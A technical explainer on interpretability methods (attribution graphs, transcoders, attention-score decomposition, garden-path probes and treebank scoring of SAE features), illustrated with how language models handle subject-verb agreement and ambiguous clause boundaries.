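Cross-layer transcoders make attribution graphs shorter when several MLP layers in a row strengthen the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed those steps into features in layer 1.

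The shorter graph can also leave out part of the computation. In the same example, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. The same could happen with the number trackers that Marks and colleagues found in layers 11 to 18 of Gemma. A cross-layer transcoder might represent a whole chain of trackers with one early feature, even if the later layers update the number as the clause goes on.

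Cross-layer transcoders also take more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Most analysts will use existing ones. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 1B models, and per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. It lists none for Pythia-70M, so comparing an attribution graph with an SAE circuit for agreement is easiest in Gemma.

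### Building an attribution graph

The method has seven steps:

1. Replace the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction.
2. Add an error term for each layer and token, so that the total equals the original output.
3. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt.
4. Compute the direct effect of each active feature, token embedding and error term on every later feature and on the output.
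5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role.
7. Test the result by changing features in the original model.

Step 1 alone produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, which often behaves differently from the original. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Adding the error terms from step 2 forces the outputs to match exactly on the prompt under study, so that match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

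Once step 3 has fixed attention and normalisation, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_\ell\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, $d_{s,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the fixed attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from the source's token at layer $\ell$ to the target's token at layer $\ell_t$. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term. All the edges into a feature add up to its strength before the threshold, apart from any bias.

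### One agreement sentence, with numbers

Take "The girls that the teacher sees", where the next word should be "have". Suppose a "plural subject" feature is active on "sees", and one attention head supplies its input from the earlier words. The head multiplies a plural marking by 1.5 as it copies it, and a singular marking by −1.5. All the numbers here are invented:

| Source | Strength | Attention from "sees" | Multiplier | Edge |
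|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural noun" on "girls" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| "After a plural noun" on "that" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| "Singular noun" on "teacher" | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.45 |
| Error terms | | | | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 1.90 |

The "plural subject" feature therefore has a strength of 1.9. If each unit of strength raises the logit of "have" relative to "has" by 0.5, the feature's edge to the output is 0.95.

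Unlike the SAE circuits described earlier, this graph includes "teacher", because an attribution graph needs only one prompt, not a pair with the same attractor. As with the zero baseline, it also includes features unrelated to number, such as one for "a verb comes next".

An analyst can remove much of this irrelevant material by tracing back from the difference between two logits, here "have" minus "has". By default, Hanna and colleagues' software traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. It also accepts a difference between logits, which works better for agreement.

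A graph for a plural subject can also miss an important feature because that feature is inactive. In Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that plural nouns affect the verb mostly by suppressing wu:3016, a feature that promotes singular verbs. Attribution graphs show only active features by default, so a feature that a plural noun had switched off completely would be missing from the graph for "girls", though it would appear in the graph for "girl", the other half of the minimal pair. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts for this reason.

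### Pruning and grouping

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node. The absolute values in the example add up to 2.8, so the feature on "girls" gets 1.8/2.8, or 64%, "teacher" gets 16%, "that" gets 11% and the error terms get 9%. If the "plural subject" feature accounts for half of the input to the output node, then "girls" has an influence of 0.5 × 64% = 32% along this path.

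If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, then does the same with the edges. Hanna and colleagues give 80% for nodes and 95% for edges as example settings, and Harrasse and colleagues use the same values. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep about 98% of the edge influence. Because the method ignores signs, "teacher" ranks above "that" in the example, even though "teacher" pushes towards the wrong verb. This is useful for studying attractors, but readers can't tell from a node's influence which verb it favours.

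The node threshold greatly affects the size of the graph. For one prompt in which the model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95% and 55 at 80%.

They evaluate graphs with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features, with more weight on influential nodes. It is different from the completeness measure described earlier, for which lower is better. On one example prompt, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Neither score can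 replace a measurement of faithfulness, because both are computed from the graph's edges and not by running the original model with parts removed.

Analysts then group similar features into "supernodes", such as one for all the features that mark "girls" as plural, partly because individual features can be too narrow. When Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature for saying "during" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Features that promote "are" could be just as narrow, so a graph for one sentence is weak evidence about which features the model uses for agreement in general. Hanna and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how to combine the graphs for many prompts into one account of a task.

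### Testing a graph in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change all the features in a supernode and measure the effect on later supernodes and the output. They usually reverse the sign of the features instead of setting them to zero. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass.

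Their broader measurements give a better idea of how far to trust an edge. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Information about grammatical number has to travel from the first layers to the last, so an analyst should test each link of an agreement graph separately, as well as the effect of the noun features on the verb.

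### Why the graph doesn't explain the choice of subject

In the worked example, the plural verb scores higher because the head at "sees" gives "girls" an attention weight of 0.6 and "teacher" only 0.2. If the two weights were swapped, the edge from "girls" would fall to 0.6 and the edge from "teacher" would become −1.35. The total would be −0.2, so the "plural subject" feature would be off. The features on the nouns and the head's multipliers would be unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the attention pattern, which an attribution graph takes as given.

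The features that influence where the head attends can therefore be missing from the graph. Suppose a feature on "sees" marks the end of a relative clause, and its only role is to direct attention to "girls". It has no edge to the verb when attention is fixed, so pruning removes it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their acronym example, where the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they think it mainly affects where the model attends.

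Researchers found that attribution graphs were "essentially useless" for many prompts because they don't show why the model attended to a particular token. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features promoting the word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that name. Similarly, an agreement graph that shows only a plural feature on "girls" promoting "have" doesn't explain why the model attended to "girls". The SAE circuits described earlier have the same gap, though for a different reason.

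Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed in their tests, so those tests can't reveal the missing features. An analyst could make the same change twice, once with attention fixed and once with attention allowed to change. If weakening a clause feature on "sees" changed the verb only in the second run, the feature would be affecting the verb through attention.

### Explaining where a head attends

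Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this. Before softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual streams of two tokens: the one that is looking for information, called the query, and the one it might attend to, called the key. If SAEs describe both streams as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

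$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Feature $i$, with strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, is on the query token, and feature $j$ is on the key token. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices.

The head in the example could get its attention weights like this (the numbers are again invented). A feature on "sees" for the end of a relative clause has a strength of 2.0:

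| Key token | Feature on the key token | Strength | Pair weight | Pair term | General preference for nouns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| girls | First noun in the sentence | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| teacher | Noun inside a relative clause | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The difference of 1.1 gives "girls" three times as much attention as "teacher", which matches the weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The feature on "girls" can't mark the word as a noun with a relative clause, because the model processes "girls" before "that". Information that a clause has begun is available by the time the model processes "teacher".

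If the clause feature on "sees" were removed and the other words' scores stayed the same, both nouns would score 0.7 and each would get about 35% of the attention. The "plural subject" feature would fall from 1.9 to about 0.95, so half of its strength depends on a feature that has no edge in the original graph.

Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge, so the analyst knows which attention scores to examine. The number of possible routes through successive heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers. To avoid this growth, they trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. As a result, their edges through MLP layers are no longer exact.

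In the "Aunt Sally" example, they found heads that matched name features on the key token with features on the query token. They then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only when calculating attention in selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Getting this result required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Because of such compensation, an agreement experiment that alters a single head could miss a real mechanism.

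Their examples cover repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and checking whether statements are correct, but not agreement. The method should suit agreement well, because the main question there is why one noun gets more attention than another. Some obstacles remain:

- The scores of different tokens compete, so explaining why "girls" gets attention also requires the scores for "teacher" and the other words. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand.
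- Many current models, including Pythia and Gemma, use rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between the tokens. The formula then needs an extra term for position.
- The features have to capture what the head uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov's SAEs for query and key vectors did no better than random directions, although SAEs on the residual stream might do better.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space of queries and keys into low-dimensional subspaces that people can interpret. A token gets a high attention score when the features of its key align with those of the query in these subspaces. For agreement, one could look for a subspace that separates main subjects from nouns inside an embedded clause.

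### What researchers have traced so far

Hanna and colleagues include an attribution graph for "The keys on the cabinet" in Gemma-2-2B, with features grouped into labelled supernodes. An example feature shown beside the graph seems to activate at the ends of plural noun subjects, much like the features that Marks and colleagues found. They use the graph to illustrate their software and report no interventions on it. The examples they do test involve state capitals and switching between languages.

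Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use grammatical choices to study latent planning in Qwen-3 models. By their definition, a model is planning if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". In a task involving number, the model has to choose "is" over "are" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" because the next word will be "1". In a third task, a Spanish prompt describes a sea animal with eight tentacles, and the model has to choose "el" over "la" (both mean "the") because "pulpo" (octopus) is masculine.

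Agreement usually depends on a subject that appears earlier in the text. But in "Now there is 1", the verb comes before the number, so the model has to compute how many dogs are left before it can choose between "is" and "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often do the arithmetic but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

The smallest models always chose "a" over "an", while the 14-billion-parameter model got over 80% of the "an" cases right. In its attribution graphs, "accountant" features fed into features for saying "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set features for the planned word to zero, performance fell on the "an" prompts but hardly changed on the "a" prompts. On prompts that a model had got wrong, multiplying the same features by five greatly improved its choice of "an". Multiplying random features didn't help.

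Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features directly raise the logit of "an", by changing these features while holding all the others fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features. They also consider whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, but think this is much less plausible for "is 1", where similar features appeared.

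Fixed attention is less of a problem for these tasks than for agreement across a relative clause, because the step from "accountant" to "an" happens on a single token. The results are good evidence that transcoder features can control a grammatical choice. But neither paper traces agreement across a relative clause, so the SAE circuits are still better evidence for how a model finds the subject in that case.

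Gemma-2-2B would be a good model for a transcoder study of relative clauses, since Marks and colleagues have already traced its SAE circuit for them. The study would need a separate graph for each of the four combinations of singular and plural subject and attractor, traced from the difference between two verb logits. It would also need attention scores for the heads that carry number information to the last word of the clause.

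Work on several languages suggests that such a circuit might not carry over fully from English. Harrasse and colleagues found shared features in the middle layers of their multilingual models, but the circuits for predicting determiners, such as "the" and "a", were largely specific to one language. In Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish task, the features for the planned noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The features for the noun's meaning therefore seem to be shared, while gender must come from somewhere else. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments on this task were less successful than those on "is" and "are".

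### How far to trust automatic labels

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that labelling one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. The researchers instead had the language model GPT-5 mini describe each feature, using five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

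They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had labelled for Hanna and colleagues' software. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and had to pick its one member from ten features. It chose correctly 67% of the time for human groups, 22% for random groups, and 83% for automatic groups when the annotator worked on each graph's 100 most influential features. In a second test, which used example texts instead of features, accuracy was about 82% for both human and automatic groups.

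These scores measure how well a description fits the members of its group, but not whether the features do what the label suggests. A language model that describes features in a certain style may also match descriptions in that style more easily. A test on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is more convincing. The annotator found a group for the intermediate step (here, "Texas") in 97 of 100 graphs, and amplifying or suppressing these groups changed the probability of the right answer as expected.

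The method has weaknesses that matter more for grammar than for facts about capitals. It ignores which token a feature is on, so it could put a "plural noun" feature on the subject in the same supernode as one on the attractor. Its instructions also discourage groups for uninformative patterns such as stop words (very common words like "the" and "that"), so an annotator following them could discard the features on "that" which seem to carry number in Pythia. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found that the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

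Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead label features by how they respond to new prompts. On these prompts, one feature in their capitals example is active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", which shows that it helps to produce the word "capital". From the original prompt alone, where it is active on "is", it could have been a detector for that word. The same approach could distinguish a "that" detector from a relative-clause detector.

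They tested the labels with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, leaving attention free to respond. Each one suppressed the features for one entity, such as Texas, and amplified those for another, to see whether the model's answer changed to match. These are the success rates with the best combination of features for each pair:

| Task | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
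| Author of the book a character appears in | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels were clearly better than chance in every task, but their reliability varied widely between tasks that look very similar. On the capitals task, features chosen only for their high influence in the graph succeeded 4.2% of the time, so the grouping helped beyond influence alone. All four tasks are about facts, and the rules for naming features would need to change for syntax, because when a feature is most active on a function word, the method searches up to seven tokens away for a content word. A feature most active on "that" might be named "teacher", for example.

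Automatic labels are therefore best used to suggest groups of agreement features. Before relying on a group labelled "plural subject", an analyst should check which tokens its features activate on, whether they still match the subject's number when the attractor has the opposite number, and whether swapping their values between singular and plural prompts changes the verb.

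## Testing features on sentences with ambiguous clause boundaries

The minimal pairs in agreement studies miss any feature that only marks a clause boundary, because the feature has the same value in both prompts. Researchers can find such features with garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure but turn out to have another. People slow down at the word that rules out the first interpretation.

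"The guitarist knew the song" is an ambiguous beginning of this kind. "The song" could be the object of "knew", and the sentence could end there. It could also be the subject of a new clause, as in "The guitarist knew the song was too long". If a feature for objects is active on "song", it favours the first reading while both are still possible.

### The sentences and the score

Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for such features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia they used the dictionaries from Marks and colleagues, and for Gemma those from Gemma Scope. They adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 of each type:

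| Type | Ambiguous beginning | First reading | Second reading | Verbs that force each reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | "Bill" is the object of "signed" | "Bill" starts the main clause | rejected / arrived |
| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | "Song" is the object of "knew" | "Song" starts a clause about what he knew | wrote / said |
| MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | The woman did the bringing | Someone brought the woman the mail | moved / shown |

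The score is the probability of a punctuation mark minus the probability of "was". A comma after "bill", or a full stop after "song", fits the object reading, while "was" fits the new-clause reading.

Replacing the verb shifted the score in the right direction for all three types. On the ambiguous versions, both models preferred the object reading for NP/Z but the new-clause reading for NP/S, so they did not favour the supposedly misleading object reading of "The guitarist knew the song". In Pythia, "arrived" only reduced the preference for a comma to about zero. The test version is odd because writers normally put a comma after "arrived" in such a sentence. Hanna and Mueller left MV/RR out of their main feature analysis because neither "was" nor the punctuation mark was likely enough.

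### What the circuits contain

To find the circuits, Hanna and Mueller used integrated gradients with a zero baseline, keeping features with an effect above 0.1 in Pythia and 0.12 in Gemma. They labelled the features by hand, since language models turned out to be poor at labelling syntactic ones. These are four from Pythia's residual stream:

| Layer / feature | Label | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
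| 0/8234 | The word "the" | Neither, by its meaning |
| 3/835 | Subjects of clauses like "the song was too long" | New clause |
| 4/8505 | Object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases | Object |
| 4/14907 | Ends of subordinate clauses | Depends on the word it is active on |

The last feature is the closest to a pure boundary detector. In "After the politician signed the bill", the clause ends at "bill" on the object reading and at "signed" on the other. But the feature's label may be too narrow, because one of its two published examples, "after years of watching youtube videos on that topic", isn't a subordinate clause. "End of an introductory phrase" would fit, and so would "a comma comes next". The comma label would be a problem because the score for NP/Z is the probability of a comma, so a feature that only predicts commas would look like a feature for the object reading.

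Most of the features in Pythia's circuits respond to one particular word and are in the embeddings or the first two layers. Hanna and Mueller treat many of these as shallow cues, since "the" fits both readings equally well. But a zero baseline also selects features that don't distinguish the two readings, so it could produce this result even if the model relied entirely on structure. Swapping in values from the version with "arrived" would be a better test.

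Some features have no clear interpretation. They activate apparently at random or on nearly all text, and Hanna and Mueller left them out of the analysis.

### How faithful the circuits are

| Circuit | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia, NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma, NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

None of these values is close to 1. Getting close to 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia and over 1,000 in Gemma, far too many to label by hand. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that they haven't described the full mechanism and claim only to have analysed its most influential features.

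Hanna and Mueller think the 3.48 probably means that the circuit leaves out many features that favour the object reading. It could also result from averaging the ratios for individual sentences, which lets one extreme sentence dominate. With only 24 sentences, 23 ratios of 0.5 and one of 72 would also average 3.48. The evaluation was also lenient, because it used the same sentences as the search and left the earliest layers intact (the embeddings and layer 0 in Pythia, layers 0 to 2 in Gemma). Hanna and Mueller don't report how much of the effect passes through error nodes.

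Anyone reusing the paper's thresholds should also check the scale and sign of the scores. The search score is a difference in probabilities, while the faithfulness score uses logits. The paper defines the search score as positive for the object reading, yet it reports positive effects for features that favour a new clause.

### Switching the features on and off

Hanna and Mueller changed three groups of features at once to push Pythia towards the new-clause reading of "After the politician signed the bill". On "bill", they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0. They set the end-of-clause features to 2.0 on "signed" and 0 on "bill". This reversed the model's preference, making "was" more likely than a comma. Making the opposite changes to the subject and object features and switching off features for verbs like "said" made Pythia prefer a full stop after "The guitarist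 knew the song". Changing the same number of random features had almost no effect.

The same features also reversed Pythia's preferences on a much larger benchmark with about 7,950 sentences of each type. The original sentences are only a tiny part of that benchmark, so the features aren't specific to a few nouns such as "politician" and "guitarist".

A value of 2.0 is about five to seven times the average strength of these features on the ambiguous sentences. Like the first experiment on 4:mlp:961, the test therefore shows that the features can control the next word, but not how much they affect it at their usual strength. In Gemma, the researchers used a value of 100, which they consider possible in normal text. For NP/S, this raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to 0.000000001. This reversed the preference between the two, but other continuations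 must have taken nearly all the probability, so the result is weak evidence that Gemma switched to the object reading.

### Whether the model keeps both readings

If a model represented only one reading, only the features for that reading should be active. Hanna and Mueller found that features for both readings were active on the ambiguous sentences in Pythia's layers 3 to 5. Their average strengths were 0.27 to 0.41, and over half of the features for each reading were active. They conclude that the model represents both readings at once.

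The feature selection method guarantees part of this result. Because a zero baseline leaves out inactive features, every feature in the circuit is active on at least some of the ambiguous sentences. Comparing their activity with that on the unambiguous versions would be more informative. If the object features were just as active after "arrived", their activity after "signed" wouldn't show that the model represented the object reading.

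Hanna and Mueller did compare ambiguous and unambiguous sentences using a probe that predicts, from the activations on the verb and the final noun, whether one depends on the other. On ambiguous sentences, the probe favoured the object relation for NP/Z and no relation for NP/S, but gave moderate probability to both. On unambiguous sentences, it mostly favoured the correct answer but usually still gave some probability to the reading that the verb ruled out. A probability above zero is therefore weak evidence that the model is maintaining that reading. The shift in probability between versions is stronger evidence, as is the probe's dependence on many of the same features as the model's output. In layers 3 and 4, 35–45% of the circuit's features were also among the most influential for the probe, compared with almost none expected by chance.

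Garden-path sentences surprise language models less than they surprise people, perhaps because the models keep several readings open. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested this by limiting how many readings a model could consider, using models that build explicit parse trees. Allowing fewer readings produced larger garden-path effects, but even the largest were orders of magnitude smaller than those in people. Most of the gap must have another cause, at least in models of this kind.

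The evidence looks less favourable to SAEs when all their features are considered together. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) used the strengths of all SAE features to compare words within sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarities between words suggested the misleading reading, in which "the old man" is a phrase. They also trained a dictionary that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier words and a new part. The predictable part grouped the words correctly, and the similarities it gave between words barely changed between 50 garden-path sentences and 50 unambiguous controls.

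That stability could mean the predictable part represents the right structure in both cases, but a representation that ignored structure would also be stable. Lubana and colleagues didn't test how changing features affected the model's predictions in this experiment. Their result is also compatible with Hanna and Mueller's, since a few syntactic features could determine the predicted next word even if the overall similarity mostly reflected the words themselves.

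### What happens to the reading that turns out wrong

Psychologists disagree about whether people who misread a sentence's structure repair their first reading or analyse the sentence again. Hanna and Mueller looked for both processes in Gemma by asking it questions about complete sentences. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that someone fed the boy chicken and he smiled, so the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. They counted the process as repair if Gemma's answers relied on the earlier features for subjects and objects, and as reanalysis if Gemma built new syntactic features instead of using those.

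Gemma answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly. Pythia scored 50% on both, often by giving the same answer every time. The circuits for answering questions shared almost no features with the earlier circuits (0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z). Their strongest features mostly promoted "Yes" or "No" in general. One kind, for example, is active on phrases like "Certainly". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma does neither repair nor reanalysis in the human sense.

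The search may have missed the relevant features if it averages effects across questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and questions whose correct answer is "No", because opposite effects cancel. A subject feature that correctly pushed the model towards "Yes" on the first kind and "No" on the second could average to zero, while the effect of a feature that pushed it towards "Yes" on both would not cancel.

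Ablating the ten strongest features for either reading avoids this problem, and it usually changed accuracy very little. But with two questions for each of 24 sentences, each answer changes accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The largest changes were on the NP/Z questions, after ablating features found with MV/RR sentences. Ablating the features for the correct reading lowered the number of right answers from 34 to 29, and ablating those for the misleading reading raised it from 34 to 38. Both changes are in the direction one would expect if syntactic features affected the answers, but the sample is too small to rely on.

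A transformer also can't literally repair its analysis of a sentence, because later words can't change the activations it has already computed. When it reaches "ran" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the activations on "deer" are fixed, so "ran" and the words after it can only draw on different parts of the context. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested which parts they use. After such a sentence, models were more likely to treat "the baby" as an object in an unrelated sentence beginning "While the nurse washed the baby". The effect was positive in all 22 models and was on average 76% as large as the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

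Ding then replaced the activations on "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted", where the deer is clearly the subject. This left an average of 37% of the effect across nine models, but only about 1% in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activations on "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. The activations on the noun therefore retain the rejected reading, which continues to influence later text.

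Follow-up questions are a doubtful test of whether a wrong reading persists. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, Ding found that the sentences with the most lingering wrong answers weren't the ones with the largest effect on later text. Ding worked with whole activations and probes, so the natural next experiment would be to change only the object features on "the deer". Changing a single feature may not be enough, because shifting the activations along the probe's direction reduced the effect more than random shifts did in only three of seven models. The effect was also tiny for NP/S sentences, so we can learn little from these results about the guitarist example.

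### Separating a clause boundary from a particular word

Changing the verb keeps "the bill" the same while changing its role, so a feature for the word "bill" should stay constant and a feature for objects should change. That still isn't enough, because a feature on "bill" might only record that the verb was transitive. Adding a comma changes the role without changing the verb, but then a feature might only record the comma. Ding's solution for measuring effects on later text is to vary both, and the same arithmetic works for a feature's strength. These strengths on "bill" are invented:

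| What the feature records | signed the bill | arrived the bill | signed, the bill | arrived, the bill | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bill" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| A transitive verb came before | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No comma so far | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The noun is an object | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The contrast is the difference between the first two columns minus the difference between the next two. Only the object feature gets a score above zero. A subject feature would get a negative score.

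A feature that responds to any transitive verb directly followed by a noun phrase would also pass. "After the letter was signed the bill" can identify such a feature, because the verb and noun phrase are still adjacent but "the bill" can't be the object. Ding's version of this test suggests that it matters more in some models than in others. The passive sentence had a median of 12% of the garden-path effect across 22 models, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. In those models, an "object noun" feature could depend partly on which words are adjacent.

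## Checking features against parts of speech, dependencies and constituents

A few contrasting sentences can rule out one description of a feature, but they can't show how well the feature matches a grammatical category in ordinary text. For that, an analyst needs a treebank, a collection of texts in which linguists have labelled the grammar of every sentence. The labels can be parts of speech (such as noun and verb), dependency relations (which link each word to the word it depends on) or constituents (groups of words that form a phrase). These are some of the labels for "The girls that the teacher sees have bikes". The first two columns of labels follow Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme:

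| Word | Part of speech | Dependency relation | Constituent boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| girls | Noun | Subject of "have" | |
| that | Pronoun | Object of "sees" | Start of the relative clause |
| teacher | Noun | Subject of "sees" | End of a noun phrase |
| sees | Verb | Modifier of "girls" | End of the clause and of the whole subject |
| have | Verb | Main verb | Start of the verb phrase |

### Scoring a feature as a detector

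The check has five steps:

1. Run the model on the text and record the strength of every feature on every token.
2. Choose a cut-off above which a feature counts as active.
3. Score each feature as a detector of each label, using half of the text.
4. Score the best features again on the other half, alongside controls.
5. Change those features and measure the effect on the model's output.

The second half of the text is needed because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features probably contains some that match a rare label by chance.

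Treebanks label words, but features activate on tokens, so the analyst has to pick one token for each word. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses the first token, because information about the word first becomes available there. For grammatical number, the last token is a better choice, because at "up", the first token of "upholds", Pythia hasn't yet processed the singular ending.

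Some labels also depend on later words. A treebank labels "song" as a subject in "The guitarist knew the song was too long", so under this scoring the object features that Hanna and Mueller found in such sentences would count as mistakes. It is fairer to score a relation on the later of the two words it links.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, define the scores like this, where $A$ is the set of examples with the label and $F$ is the set on which the feature is active:

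$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 2,000 nouns. Of these, 400 are plural, and 100 of the plural nouns refer to people. A feature is active on 90 of those 100 and on 10 pronouns such as "they".

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
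|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun for a person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Plural noun | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Noun | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Universal Dependencies has no label for people, so the best F1 from the treebank's labels alone would be 0.36. The analyst would have to read the plural nouns that the feature misses to find the better description. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1, because a feature that was never active would match the "plural noun" label on 96% of tokens, compared with 96.8% for this feature.

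The cut-off can hide a feature's sensitivity to number. In an earlier example, a feature on "that" had a strength of 3.0 after "girls" and 2.6 after "girl". With a cut-off of zero, it is active in both cases and looks useless as a detector of plural subjects, but a cut-off of 2.8 separates the two cases perfectly. The analyst should therefore try several cut-offs on the first half of the text, or use Cliff's delta, which doesn't need one.

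### How features and categories can fail to match

The scores can follow four patterns:

| Pattern | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for the category | High precision and high recall | A feature active on all plural nouns |
| Splitting | Several features with high precision and low recall, which cover the category together | One feature for plural people and one for plural objects |
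| One feature for several categories | High recall but low precision for each label, and a high F1 for the labels combined | A feature for "have" both after plural subjects and in "to have" |
| Absorption | High precision, with gaps in recall that a more specific feature fills | A plural feature that is off on "children", where a "children" feature is on |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the last pattern absorption and measured it, along with splitting, on a simpler task: recognising a word's first letter. To detect splitting, they trained a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. One dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words starting with "l" and with "L". This kind of split does little harm, because the difference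 between the features is easy to describe.
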